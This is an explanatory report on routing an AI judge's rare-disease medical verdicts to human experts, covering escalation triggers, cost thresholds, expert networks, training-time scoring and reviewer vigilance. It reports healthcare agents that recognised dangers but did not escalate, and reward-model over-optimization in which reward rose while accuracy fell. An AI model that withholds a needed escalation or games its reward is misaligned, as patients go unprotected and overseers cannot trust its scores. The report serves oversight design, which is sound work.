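*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) raises the opposite objection to confidence thresholds. Models learn from fewer examples of small groups, so they are less confident about those groups and abstain on them most often. The paper treats this as unfair because the people affected get no decision. For a patient with a rare disease, the objection applies mainly when no expert takes the case after the model abstains.

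### Triggers that do not use the judge's confidence

A confidence threshold won't catch a wrong verdict that the judge is confident in, so a developer also needs escalation triggers that don't depend on the judge's confidence. Each trigger catches some errors and misses others.

**Unfamiliar input.** A program can compare each new case with the calibration set and escalate it if it finds nothing similar. The comparison can be as simple as counting the calibration cases that share the proposed diagnosis and the main findings. This should catch a patient with a strange combination of symptoms. It will miss a patient whose rare disease shows up as a common symptom, such as nosebleeds, because the calibration set will contain many similar cases. It may also flag common illnesses described in unusual abbreviations.

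*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of financial language models, shows how much disagreement between different judges can catch. Two judges, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, checked the same 3,000 answers and agreed on 91.6%. Without seeing the verdicts, one of the researchers then labelled all 252 answers on which the judges disagreed and 252 on which they agreed.

The DeepSeek judge differed from the researcher on an estimated 8.6% of all answers. Based on the published figures, only about 40% of those errors were in cases where the two judges disagreed. Escalating the disagreements would have meant reviewing about one answer in twelve. This would have caught far more errors than reviewing the same number of answers at random, but it would still have missed most of them.

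Disagreement between judges will probably catch a smaller share of errors on rare diseases, where judges are more likely to make the same mistakes. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) combines several judges with a formal error limit and can pass a pair of answers to people. If the judges share a blind spot, this limit, like any other overall limit, can be met even when they get many rare cases wrong.

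**Severity.** Some answers deserve an expert's attention even if they are probably right, because a mistake could kill someone. The developer should assess the harm that would follow if the worst plausible alternative were true. "Fragile capillaries, no treatment needed" sounds harmless, but if the patient has HHT, leaving it untreated can cause serious bleeding. The judge therefore has to list alternatives before anyone can apply this trigger.

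The developer can require the judge to quote the guideline or rubric passage that covers the case, and escalate the case if the judge finds none. In the Thai bar examination study, this would have flagged the question that the official grading rules did not cover and the examiners disagreed on. A judge may quote an irrelevant passage rather than report that none applies, so a separate check should confirm that the passage fits the patient's age, condition and other treatments.

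**Repeated failure to resolve the problem** is a trigger for escalation that England has made into a rule for family doctors. The government and NHS England introduced Jess's Rule in September 2025, naming it after Jessica Brady, who died of cancer at 27 after contacting her doctors' practice more than 20 times. Under the rule, doctors should rethink a case after three appointments if they still have no well-supported diagnosis or the symptoms are getting worse. They might review the earlier appointments, ask a colleague for a second opinion, order more tests or refer the patient to a specialist.

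The strength of Jess's Rule is that it does not depend on the doctor feeling unsure. The patient's record shows the three visits, and a doctor who was confident each time should still reconsider. An AI system could follow the same rule by escalating when a user returns a third time with the same problem, or when an answer has failed review three times.

This works only if the count follows the patient. Patients with rare diseases often move from doctor to doctor, so a count that restarted with each new doctor might never reach three. An AI system that treats every conversation as new would have the same problem. The trigger is also slow by design, and doesn't help in an emergency or when a patient does not come back.

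### Setting a threshold from the costs

Escalating every case that meets any of these triggers could swamp the experts, so the developer has to decide how much risk justifies a referral. Suppose p is the probability that a case contains an error an expert would correct, M is the cost of missing it, and C is the cost of sending the case to the expert. Escalation is worthwhile if the expected cost of a miss is greater than the cost of the referral:

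p × M > C, or p > C / M

Suppose an expert review costs $200. If an error would cause $400 worth of harm, the developer should escalate only when the chance of an error exceeds 50%. If the error would leave a treatable metabolic disease untreated and cause $20,000 worth of harm, the threshold is 1%. If the expert would catch only half of such errors, the benefit of a referral halves, so the threshold doubles to 2%.

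In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) based its 2015 guideline for suspected cancer on a risk threshold of about 3% in adults. If at least about 3 in 100 people with a certain set of symptoms turn out to have cancer, a patient with those symptoms should have an urgent referral or test. Earlier guidance had generally corresponded to a risk of about 5%, and NICE used a threshold below 3% for children and young people. Its committee chose the 3% figure by judgment, not from a formula, but the figure implies that missing a cancer is about 33 times as bad as making a referral.

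At that threshold, about 97 of every 100 patients referred turn out not to have cancer. A sensible rule produces many false alarms when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. A developer who judged an escalation rule by the share of escalated cases that contained an error would wrongly conclude that such a rule performs terribly.

NICE turned the 3% threshold into lists of symptoms, ages and test results, so doctors can apply it by reading a patient's notes instead of estimating the risk themselves. Developers could do the same for a judge, with specialists deciding in advance which combinations of findings require a referral.

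Such a list might require a referral when two signs appear together. In the earlier example of a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, the first sign alone left the risk below 3%, but adding the second raised it above 3%, even when the common illness often caused the second sign too. The doctor would not have to believe that the rare disease was the most likely explanation to refer the patient.

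The formula doesn't work when nobody can put a sensible price on the harm. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes a way to handle this in systems that route work between models and people. It adds up the costs of computing, retries, human review and each type of failure that has a price, weighting each failure by its probability. For harms such as a severe clinical error, it instead sets a maximum probability that can't be exceeded, whatever the savings elsewhere. It also recommends that escalation remain possible after a model has written its answer, because a case can look routine until a search fails or the evidence conflicts.

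A maximum probability of severe error is hard to verify. To show with 90% confidence that such an error happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, a developer would need about 2,300 cases in a row without one, and is unlikely to have that many for a rare disease. For these errors, a fixed rule that sends every case of a certain type to an expert is more practical than a threshold based on an estimated probability.

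### Recognising a risk and not escalating

A trigger is useful only if the system acts on it. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (October 2026), Zheng, Yao and colleagues tested whether AI agents do. They wrote 40 healthcare scenarios, such as requests for repeat prescriptions and calls to a nurse, and made ten versions of each. In some versions, a fact was missing or out of date, two sources conflicted, or a warning sign arrived after the request. The agent had to answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate to a person.

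The researchers tested five open models, instructing them to check for all of these problems and warning them that a missed escalation was worse than an unnecessary one. The models still missed between 32% and 97% of the escalations the researchers considered necessary. The largest model chose an acceptable action in 97% of the straightforward versions but missed 32% of the necessary escalations across the whole test, usually asking for clarification instead.

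The models often identified the danger in their explanations, but in at least two cases their responses would not have brought the patient to a clinician's attention. In one, a model was handling a repeat prescription for a thyroid hormone when it was told that the patient had palpitations, tremor and weight loss. It recognised these as signs of too much thyroid hormone, but asked for clarification. In the other, the request was to give a patient more potassium, but a new blood test showed that the patient's level was already dangerously high. The model described the danger correctly and abstained, with a stated confidence of 95%.

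The models' stated confidence was little help in deciding which cases to escalate. It averaged between 83% and 95% and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. When Zheng and colleagues tuned an escalation rule based on confidence alone, the best version left every model's decisions unchanged. The warning in the instructions made one model worse, which then escalated 52% of the cases that needed it, down from 64%.

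They then used a simple program to search each case for phrases that suggested a conflict, missing information or a serious symptom, and combined the results with the model's confidence. If the total was high enough, the program escalated the case whatever the model had chosen. Missed escalations fell to between 12% and 24%, while 7% to 17% of the cases that did not need escalation were escalated anyway. The program worked as well or better without the model's confidence.

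The program depended on exact wording, however. In a separate test, it recognised all 30 phrases but none of their paraphrases. For example, it found "shortness of breath" but not "dyspnea", the medical term for the same thing. A method that compared meanings instead of exact words recognised most of the paraphrased symptoms but only 30% of the paraphrases for missing information. For the largest model, the program's advantage also disappeared when Zheng and colleagues left out cases with more than one acceptable action.

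The audit has other limits. One researcher decided which cases needed escalation, no clinician checked those decisions, and all the scenarios were invented. The largest model had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and today's leading systems, which are far larger, may do much better. The audit also tested agents on handling requests, not on grading answers.

The scoring also penalized missed escalations fairly lightly. The researchers gave one point for each correct decision and deducted one for an unnecessary escalation and five for a missed one. With those values, escalating gives a better expected score only when the chance that it is needed exceeds 25%. That is more than eight times the risk at which NICE would refer an adult with suspected cancer, so by NICE's standard the models' missed escalations deserved a larger penalty.

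A developer can separate recognising a risk from acting on it. The judge fills in a short form that lists any warning signs, conflicts, missing facts and dangerous alternatives, and an ordinary program escalates the case if certain boxes are ticked. The judge can read "dyspnea" and "shortness of breath" as the same symptom, but it cannot choose to ask a question instead of escalating the case. It can still fail to tick a box, so the developer should test the form on rare cases with known warning signs, described in words the developer didn't use when designing it.

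## Sending escalated cases to the right expert and scoring them meanwhile

Escalating a case is useful only if it reaches someone who can judge it. Patients with rare diseases often spend years looking for such a person, and the networks medicine has built to shorten that search are a good model for routing a judge's cases. Unlike hospitals, developers who use a judge's scores to train another model may also need to score a case before the expert has looked at it.

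### Where patients lose time

The broadest figures come from Rare Barometer, a survey programme run by the patient alliance EURORDIS. *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays* (Faye, Crocione and colleagues, 2024) analyses answers about 6,507 patients in 41 European countries, all with a confirmed diagnosis. On average, 4.7 years passed between the first symptoms and the diagnosis, including 4.3 years after the patient first saw a health professional. The median was about nine months. The average was much higher because a quarter of the patients waited more than five years.

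About 73% of the patients had been misdiagnosed at least once. The survey's definition of misdiagnosis was broad and included cases where doctors neglected symptoms, did not take them seriously or attributed them to psychological causes. More than a fifth of the patients had consulted at least eight professionals.

Doctors had referred 60% of the patients to a centre of expertise, a hospital unit that specialises in certain rare diseases. These patients waited 4.3 years on average for a diagnosis, and the others waited 5.4. After adjustment for age, country and other factors, the odds of a longer wait were 1.17 times as high without a referral. A referral could shorten only the wait after the first medical contact. For that part, the odds were 1.10 times as high without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

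A retrospective survey can't show whether referral speeds up diagnosis. Centres may receive the hardest cases, which would hide their benefit, or they may mostly see patients whose local doctors were already good. Other results from the survey would also be misleading if read as causal. Patients who had genetic tests waited longer for a diagnosis, but the tests probably ended many of the searches. Waits were also longer in Northern Europe than in Eastern, Central and Southern Europe, perhaps because patients with difficult diseases in the poorer countries never get a diagnosis and so weren't counted.

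At the German clinic studied by Willmen and colleagues, the 78 patients took an average of 1,546 days to reach the expert, who then needed 55 days to confirm a diagnosis. For 31 of them, other doctors had already done the decisive tests, but nobody had interpreted the results correctly. The study had no control group, and the expert had the advantage of seeing selected patients with thick files. Still, those 31 patients needed someone who could interpret their existing results rather than more information.

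Indirect referral also seems to delay diagnosis. *Is Newborn Screening the Ultimate Strategy to Reduce Diagnostic Delays* (Saich, Brown and colleagues, 2020) cites a European survey of Pompe disease, an inherited muscle disease that often kills untreated infants within a year. Seeing several professionals in turn lengthened the delay for infants by 200% compared with direct referral to a specialist centre. The article comes from a patient association campaigning for newborn screening, but one of its cases, a boy who died at 32 months, shows how a waiting list can delay diagnosis. When he was two months old, his family doctor put him on a waiting list for a paediatrician. He was still waiting four months later when an infection put him in hospital, where blood tests gave the diagnosis in ten days.

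### How expert centres take and close cases

In Germany, a doctor who suspects a rare disease can send the patient to one of 37 "A-centres" without knowing which disease it is. The A-centre then passes the patient on to a specialised "B-centre". Hannover Medical School has six B-centres for kidney disease alone.

In 2017 the European Union set up 24 European Reference Networks, each covering a group of diseases, to help patients whose country has no suitable expert. *European Reference Networks* (Graessner, Ripp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the networks now link about 1,600 expert centres in 375 hospitals. A doctor can present a patient on a secure online platform, so that specialists abroad can advise without the patient travelling. The networks discussed more than 4,900 cases this way in seven years, or about 700 a year, which is very few given that their centres reported 416,234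 patients in 2024.

*A critical evaluation of the EU-virtual consultation platform (CPMS)* (White, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) examines why doctors in the network for rare hormonal diseases used the platform so little. With the patient's consent, a doctor opens a "panel", enters anonymised data and invites experts to discuss the case. The lead doctor closes the panel by signing it off, which produces a document recording the outcome. Doctors said these discussions improved care, but the network opened only 144 panels between 2018 and early 2022, little more than one for each of its 111 centres.

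The main obstacles were trouble logging in, lack of time and not knowing that the platform existed. Panels were most frequent in late 2020, after the network set up a helpdesk. The number fell to 30 in 2021, when the helpdesk was short of staff, though the pandemic may explain part of that fall. The platform's developers have since made most data fields optional, and the European Commission has tried paying €200 for each completed panel.

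Some doctors gave up and phoned or emailed a colleague instead. This may have served the patient just as well, but it would be a concern for a developer, because a phone call leaves no recorded verdict for testing or training a judge.

### When no specialist has the answer

*Meeting Patients' Right to the Correct Diagnosis* (Gainotti, Mascalzoni and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two reasons a patient can lack a diagnosis. The patient may have a known disease but not have reached the right clinic, or may have a disease that nobody has described yet, in which case there is no right clinic.

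Undiagnosed-disease programmes take both kinds of patient. In the American Undiagnosed Diseases Network (UDN), clinicians and genetic counsellors at one site summarise the patient's records and decide whether a full evaluation might help, according to *Joint, multifaceted genomic analysis enables diagnosis of diverse, ultra-rare monogenic presentations*. UDN's *Quarterly Report Summer 2026* (2026) reports that, of 8,967 cases submitted by the end of June, the network had closed 54.4% after reviewing the records and assigned 3,822 to further evaluation. It had diagnosed 1,054 people, about three in ten of those it had evaluated and 12% of those who applied.

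Genome-scale sequencing produced 78.5% of the network's diagnoses, and only 7.8% rested mainly on clinical findings. An expert could not have confirmed most of the diagnoses from the patients' notes alone. Some cases that a judge escalates will have the same problem, so experts need a way to reply that a case cannot be settled without a particular test.

The network turns away many applicants. *Characteristics of undiagnosed diseases network applicants* (Walley, Pena and colleagues, 2018) compared 151 refused applications with 50 accepted ones. Family doctors wrote 56% of the refused referrals but only 8% of the accepted ones. The refused patients had fewer measurable abnormalities and more symptoms such as pain and fatigue. The most common reason for refusal was that the network was unlikely to find a diagnosis. That judgment may well have been right, but only a third of the refused applicants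 received specific advice, such as a test to request or a type of specialist to see.

Diagnosis rates are a poor guide to which programme is best. *International Undiagnosed Diseases Programs (UDPs)* (Curic, Ewans and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 programmes, whose rates ranged from 3% to 67%. The 3% came from a European project that reported only on reanalysing old genetic data, and the 67% from a Spanish programme that had completed the analysis for just 30 patients. South Africa's programme reached 51%, largely because its patients had never had access to sequencing. Similarly, a specialist team that settles nearly every case a judge sends may just be receiving easy cases.

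When a programme finds no diagnosis, it can keep the case open. Matchmaker Exchange, a network of databases, lets doctors search for a second patient with similar features and a variant in the same gene. Doctors can also reanalyse old genetic data later. Curic and colleagues cite a review of 27 articles in which this improved the diagnosis rate by a median of 15%, because researchers had linked more genes to diseases in the meantime. Sweden's programme recommends a new referral every three to five years.

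### A route for a judge's cases

A developer can borrow most of these arrangements. Before putting the judge into use, they should list the kinds of case it is likely to escalate and name a person or team for each, with a deputy and a time limit. A question about an enzyme deficiency then goes straight to a metabolic specialist, without a general reviewer having to forward it.

Many cases will arrive before anyone has named the likely problem. For example, a trigger may flag a patient with lifelong nosebleeds before anyone has mentioned HHT, an inherited blood-vessel disorder. Such cases need a general entry point like the German A-centres, staffed by someone whose job is to find the right expert for the case rather than resolve it.

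If no specialist exists, the developer should record the case as unresolved and keep its findings in searchable form. A similar case may turn up later, or a new article may explain this one. The developer can easily rerun unresolved cases every few months, which no hospital could do with its patients. The developer should also tell whoever asked the question that nobody has confirmed the answer.

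The expert's reply should fit on a short form, because busy doctors readily abandoned the European platform. Four replies cover most cases: the answer is right, the answer is wrong and should be corrected as shown, the case cannot be decided without a named test, or someone else should see it. The reply then has to go back to the person who asked. Eight of the 13 programmes that Curic and colleagues reviewed return results to the referring clinician or the centre responsible for follow-up. When an AI judge escalates a case, the developer should also store the expert's reply with the judge's original verdict.

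### Learning to defer

A fixed list of where to send each kind of case works when the kinds are clear. For other cases, a system can use methods called learning to defer, which use past cases to learn when a model should decide and when a person should.

The basic rule is to escalate a case only if the person receiving it is more likely than the model to judge it correctly. If the model has a 70% chance of being right and the available expert has a 90% chance, escalating gains 20 percentage points, which may be worth the expert's time. If the only person available is a generalist with a 60% chance, escalating makes a correct verdict less likely, however unsure the model is. A threshold on the model's confidence can't separate these two situations, because it doesn't depend on who receives the case.

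With several experts, the system picks the one with the highest value of

P(expert is right about this case) − cost of the expert's time

where the cost is expressed on the same scale as the probability. The judge keeps the case if its own chance of being right is higher than that value.

Experts also have limited time, so sending each case to the best available expert may not produce the most correct verdicts overall. Suppose specialist A would be right about a metabolic case 90% of the time and a neuromuscular case 80% of the time, while specialist B would be right 60% and 75% of the time. Each can take one case today. If the neuromuscular case arrives first and goes to A because A is better at it, B gets the metabolic case and the expected number of correct verdicts is 1.40. Giving A the metabolic case and B the neuromuscular one raises it to 1.65.

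*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits how many cases each expert can receive in each batch, such as one working day's cases. The length of the batch matters because a specialist who can review 20 cases a month cannot review all 20 in one day.

These methods fit rare diseases less well than ordinary work. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most of the research involves one model and one person, and the system learns its rule in advance from labelled cases and records of the expert's decisions. The paper instead proposes learning what each expert is good at while the work goes on, within long-run limits on workload. Both approaches rely on experts' track records, but few experts will have judged even five cases of a disease with forty known patients, and one who got all five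 right could still have a true accuracy of only 57%.

For the rarest diseases, a developer should therefore choose experts by their experience, such as how many patients with the disease they have treated. Learned routing makes more sense for broad groups like metabolic disease, where verdicts accumulate fast enough to show which experts are reliable.

### When 650 cases compete for 200 reviews

Suppose a judge handles 10,000 cases a month, of which 200 are rare. Its escalation triggers catch 80% of the rare cases and also flag 5% of the others:

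0.80 × 200 + 0.05 × 9,800 = 160 + 490 = 650

These would be good triggers, but three quarters of the cases they flag are common ones. If specialists can review only 200 cases a month and pick them at random from the 650 flagged, they will see about 49 of the rare ones.

A middle tier can sort the cases first. It could be a general doctor with good reference sources, or a stronger AI judge that has to search the literature. The table shows how many rare cases the specialists would review under different arrangements. Where more than 200 cases reach them, it assumes they randomly choose which ones to review.

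| Arrangement | Cases sent to specialists | Rare cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| No middle tier | 650 | about 49 |
| Middle tier forwards 90% of rare cases and 40% of common ones | 340 | about 85 |
| Middle tier forwards 90% of rare cases and 10% of common ones | 193 | 144 |
| Same as the row above, but with wider triggers | 367 | about 93 |

The wider triggers in the last row catch 95% of the rare cases and flag 20% of the others. They catch 30 more rare cases than the original triggers, but specialists review about 50 fewer rare cases because common cases take up so many of their reviews. The middle tier's monthly work also rises from 650 cases to 2,150, or from 54 hours to 179 at five minutes a case. A developer who wants more sensitive triggers also needs more reviewers or a better middle tier.

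Even the best arrangement in the table misses 56 of the 200 rare cases. The triggers never flag 40 of them, and the middle tier sends back another 16. A middle tier built on the same family of models as the judge would probably send back more, since it could easily make the same mistake of attributing the nosebleeds to fragile capillaries. One safeguard is to let the middle tier send back a case only when the common diagnosis explains every unusual finding in the notes.

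With the weaker middle tier, 340 cases arrive each month but only 200 can be reviewed, so after a year 1,680 are waiting. The US National Institutes of Health had a similar backlog in the programme that preceded the Undiagnosed Diseases Network. Ghose reports in *Undiagnosed Diseases Overwhelm NIH* that the programme temporarily stopped taking applications to clear it, after receiving 1,900 and selecting 450. Developers should decide beforehand what happens when the queue is full. Reviewing the cases with the greatest potential harm first is better than reviewing the oldest first, and much better than letting the judge's original verdicts stand by default.

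The total of 200 reviews can also be misleading, because specialists are not interchangeable. If 60 of the 144 rare cases are metabolic and the metabolic specialist has time for only 20, the other 40 will wait while other specialists have free hours.

### Scoring a case that is still waiting

When a judge's scores are used to train another model, the developer has to decide what to do with an escalated case before an expert has scored it. The developer can drop it, give it a neutral score, use a cautious estimate or wait for the expert.

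The effects are easiest to see in a common form of reinforcement learning, where a model writes several answers to the same prompt and the training program compares each answer's score with the group's average. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. Suppose the prompt describes the patient with nosebleeds and the model writes eight answers. Three reward models score the answers and disagree about some of them, so the system escalates the case. The last three columns show how far each answer is above or below the group's average under different scores. The figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

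| Answers | Scores from the three reward models | Average of the three | Lowest of the three | Specialist's later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four blame fragile capillaries | 4, 4, 4 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Two suggest HHT and further tests | 8, 5, 2 | +1 | −1 | +5 |
| One invents a clotting disorder | 7, 3, 2 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| One says that nosebleeds are harmless | 2, 2, 2 | −2 | −1 | −3 |

**Dropping the prompt** means the model learns nothing from any of the eight answers. This does no immediate harm, but if the system drops every difficult case, the model trains only on the easy ones.

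**A neutral score** has the same effect as dropping the prompt if all eight answers get it, because none is then above or below the average. If only the disputed answers get it, it can distort training, because a reward model's scores have no fixed level and 0 may be far from the group's average. Suppose the two HHT answers and the invented disorder each get 0 while the other five keep their scores. The group's average is then 2.25, so the correct answers are 2.25 points below it and training discourages them.

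Setting the disputed answers to the average of the other five, 3.6, avoids the penalty. But it still leaves the fragile-capillaries answer slightly above average, and it gives the model an incentive to get weak answers escalated. The answer that calls nosebleeds harmless would score higher if it made the reward models disagree enough to escalate it, because it would then get the average instead of a low score. Treating all eight answers as a single undecided case removes that incentive.

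**A cautious estimate** uses the lowest of several scores, or subtracts a penalty that grows with the disagreement between reward models. In the example, it correctly pushes the model away from the invented disorder. But it also pushes the model away from HHT, because one of the reward models does not recognise the disease, and towards fragile capillaries, which all three rate as acceptable. This method favours familiar answers, so it is better suited to preventing reckless answers than to teaching rare diagnoses.

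**Waiting for the specialist** gives the only column in which the HHT answers clearly score best. But by the time the verdict arrives, the model may have changed so much that it no longer writes answers like these eight. The developer can still turn the verdict into a reference answer or a short rubric, then have the current model answer the same prompt again. The specialist's ranking of the eight answers can also supply up to 28 new comparison pairs for the reward models, though they all concern one patient.

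It therefore seems safest to withhold the whole prompt by default until the expert gives a verdict. A training prompt, unlike a patient, isn't harmed by waiting. If no verdict arrives before training ends, the developer can save the prompt for the next round.

### What several reward models can and cannot correct

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that using several reward models together, called an ensemble, improved training by reducing over-optimization. Ensembles worked better when their members had started from different random values before first learning from text than when they differed only in their later training on preferences. Neither kind eliminated over-optimization, because the members shared some patterns of error.

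*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses why. In simplified form, the score that one reward model gives an answer is the sum of four parts:

score = true quality + offset for the prompt + shared error + the model's own error

The offset is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it does not affect which answer scores highest. Averaging several reward models reduces the errors specific to each model but not the error they share, which does not show up as disagreement between them.

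The benefit of adding reward models to an ensemble runs out quickly. Suppose eight answers are equally good, and the models' shared error and each model's own error vary independently from answer to answer, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. A single model overrates the top-scoring answer by about 2.0 points on average. An ensemble of four overrates it by about 1.6, and no ensemble, however large, reduces the average below 1.4.

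*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model on school mathematics problems with several language models as judges. The reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as had also happened with one judge. The researchers could see the fall because the problems had known answers, but a developer training a model on rare-disease questions would see only the rising reward.

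Ensembles also take more compute to train and run. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less compute because the members share most of one network and differ only in their final layer. It cites a comparison in which ensembles with separate LoRA weights, the small added sets of weights used to train PrecepTron, resisted over-optimization better. So making the members more alike to save compute seems to reduce the protection.

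A developer can reasonably escalate a case when reward models disagree, but should still apply the other triggers when they agree. In the example, all three models gave fragile capillaries the same score.

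## Keeping human reviewers accurate when errors are rare

A specialist who knows a disease well can still overlook a judge's mistake about it. Someone who has approved fifty correct verdicts in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong and may read it less carefully. People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites an early experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

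Researchers suspect three reasons why people miss rare targets. People who expect to find nothing give up sooner. They also want stronger evidence before they report anything, which psychologists call a stricter criterion. And their eyes are less likely to go first to things that resemble the target. A specialist checking an AI grader's verdict on the patient with lifelong nosebleeds might stop reading before the family history, dismiss it as a coincidence, or skim past it because every mistake they had found that month was about drug doses.

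A stricter criterion causes more misses but fewer false alarms. A remedy that only makes people readier to say "yes" will reduce misses but cause more false alarms, so it is important to measure both. Nearly all of this research is about searching images, while checking a verdict mostly means reading and thinking, so the effect could be weaker or stronger there.

### Fifty cancers hidden in routine work

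Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on radiologists at a large American hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms into the normal workload, 50 with a confirmed cancer and 50 without. This raised the share of mammograms showing cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Each inserted case went to one of 14 radiologists, who had agreed to be studied. None reported recognising an inserted case.

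Nine months after the last of these readings, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, knowing it was a study. They missed 12% of the cancers on average. In routine work, the radiologists had missed 30% of the same cancers, or 15 of the 50. In the later session, all six found the same seven of those 15, and at least one found each of the other eight, so every missed cancer was visible.

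The radiologists raised somewhat fewer false alarms in routine work (20%) than in the session (27%), though this difference could be due to chance. A looser criterion alone would not explain the better results in the session, because under the standard statistical model, loosening it enough to find 88% of the cancers instead of 70% would have raised false alarms from 20% to about 42%. The radiologists therefore seem to have been better at telling cancers from healthy tissue in the session, although 100 cases give only a rough estimate.

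The comparison is imperfect because the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than how common cancer was. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real. But false alarms in the laboratory worried no patients, which may have made radiologists more willing to report cancer there. A cleaner experiment is nearly impossible, because radiologists would notice if half their patients in the clinic suddenly had cancer, and a laboratory study with realistic cancer rates would require them to read thousands of normal mammograms.

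### What researchers have tried

Most attempts to reduce the effect have failed, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Making people wait before answering did not remove it, and neither did showing them half of the display at a time or using an eye tracker to point out areas they had not looked at. The effect did disappear when people were told to pick whichever item looked most like the target, even if they doubted that a target was there. But it came back when they then had to decide whether the item really was a target.

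Kunar and colleagues tried to motivate volunteers without medical training to find cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. They told some volunteers that they were missing about 40% of cancers, twice as many as most people, regardless of their actual performance. These volunteers then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and were not significantly better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. Signing a pledge to do their best helped volunteers who searched for letters, but not those who searched mammograms. Stressing the medical importance of the task did reduce misses. A developer could easily copy that by telling reviewers what happens to a patient when an error gets through. False feedback would be a bad idea, since reviewers who found out would stop trusting real feedback.

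Breast-screening programmes in Europe and Australia use double reading, in which two people check each case. Researchers disagree about whether this reduces the low-prevalence effect. They even disagree about what a 2007 study by Wolfe and colleagues showed, with Kunar and colleagues citing it as evidence that double reading helps and Becker and colleagues as evidence that it doesn't. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, are also sceptical, noting that when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Two specialists who learned about a disease from the same few articles could easily miss the same cases.

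### Experiments with probe cases

A more promising idea is to mix probe cases with known answers into people's normal work. Airports do this in baggage screening with a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener it was fictitious as soon as they spot it. Airports use it mainly to train and monitor staff. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than those without it, but the performance data are secret.

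Becker and colleagues tested whether probes themselves improve detection in four experiments in which students searched for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. In the first, 102 students looked at 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In another round, they also saw 50 probes, each followed by feedback that circled any T. Some students saw the probes scattered through the round, always with a T, while others saw them in a single block, half of them with a T. Both arrangements helped students find more of the Ts in the non-probe displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

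In the second experiment, 160 students searched for two targets at once, the letters T and O. The more often a letter appeared in the probes, the more the students improved at finding it. When every probe contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other.

The third experiment used an eye tracker to see why. With probes, 32 students found 75.6% of targets, compared with 68.0% without them, but they did not inspect significantly more items before giving up. Instead, they looked first at items resembling the letter that appeared in most of the probes, and the share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from better guidance of where they looked. Longer searching may also have contributed, since students in the other three experiments took more time before deciding there was no target.

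The fourth experiment removed the feedback for about half of the 81 students. Probes still helped, so they probably work mainly by making the target seem less rare. Students found the commonly probed letter 78.9% of the time, up from 70.5%, while their rate for the other letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. The students who got feedback did better overall, but that average includes a round without probes, when nobody got feedback, so the two groups may simply have differed in ability.

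Chen and Howe had hoped to show that probes, which they call catch trials, could beat double reading. They compared the two methods using roughly the same amount of work. In double reading, two people searched each image for a target that appeared in 4% of images, and a third settled disagreements. In the probe method, one person searched each image and used the time saved to search probes, which raised the share of images with a target to 44%. Reviewers then checked whatever that person had flagged in the ordinary images.

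In the more realistic of Chen and Howe's two experiments, fuzzy discs represented tumours and sharp-edged discs represented harmless lumps. With probes, people probably found more of the targets, but false alarms almost tripled to about 20%. People were no better at telling targets from everything else than under double reading. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

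These results conflict less than they seem to. Becker and colleagues compared using probes with doing nothing, and their students hardly ever mistook another letter for the target. Chen and Howe compared using probes with adding a second reader, and their targets were easy to confuse with something harmless. A judge's errors on rare diseases are probably more like Chen and Howe's targets, so a developer who plants probes should expect reviewers to raise more false alarms as well as catch more errors. Both studies mostly tested students, and Chen and Howe had only 14 first-line searchers in each experiment.

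### Planting known errors among a judge's verdicts

Suppose a specialist reviews 200 of a judge's verdicts a month, and 4 of them are wrong. If the developer adds 20 verdicts it knows are wrong, the share of errors rises from 2% to 11%, and the specialist has 10% more verdicts to review.

The planted errors have to resemble the ones the judge makes. If they are all invented citations, the specialist will probably get better at spotting invented citations, but not at noticing that "fragile capillaries" is the wrong diagnosis for a patient with HHT, the inherited blood-vessel disorder. The obvious source is errors that experts caught in earlier months. The developer should also plant some correct verdicts that look odd, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would appear perfect. Planted cases can't prepare reviewers for a type of error nobody has noticed yet.

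Probes also give a rough measure of how well reviewers are doing. If a specialist catches 14 of the 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, so a single bad month is weak evidence that a reviewer is performing poorly.

The developer has to keep planted errors out of real use. Evans and colleagues blocked their inserted mammograms from official interpretation, and told any radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report that the case had been inserted. Without similar protection, a planted verdict could reach a patient's doctor or end up in a reward model's training data.

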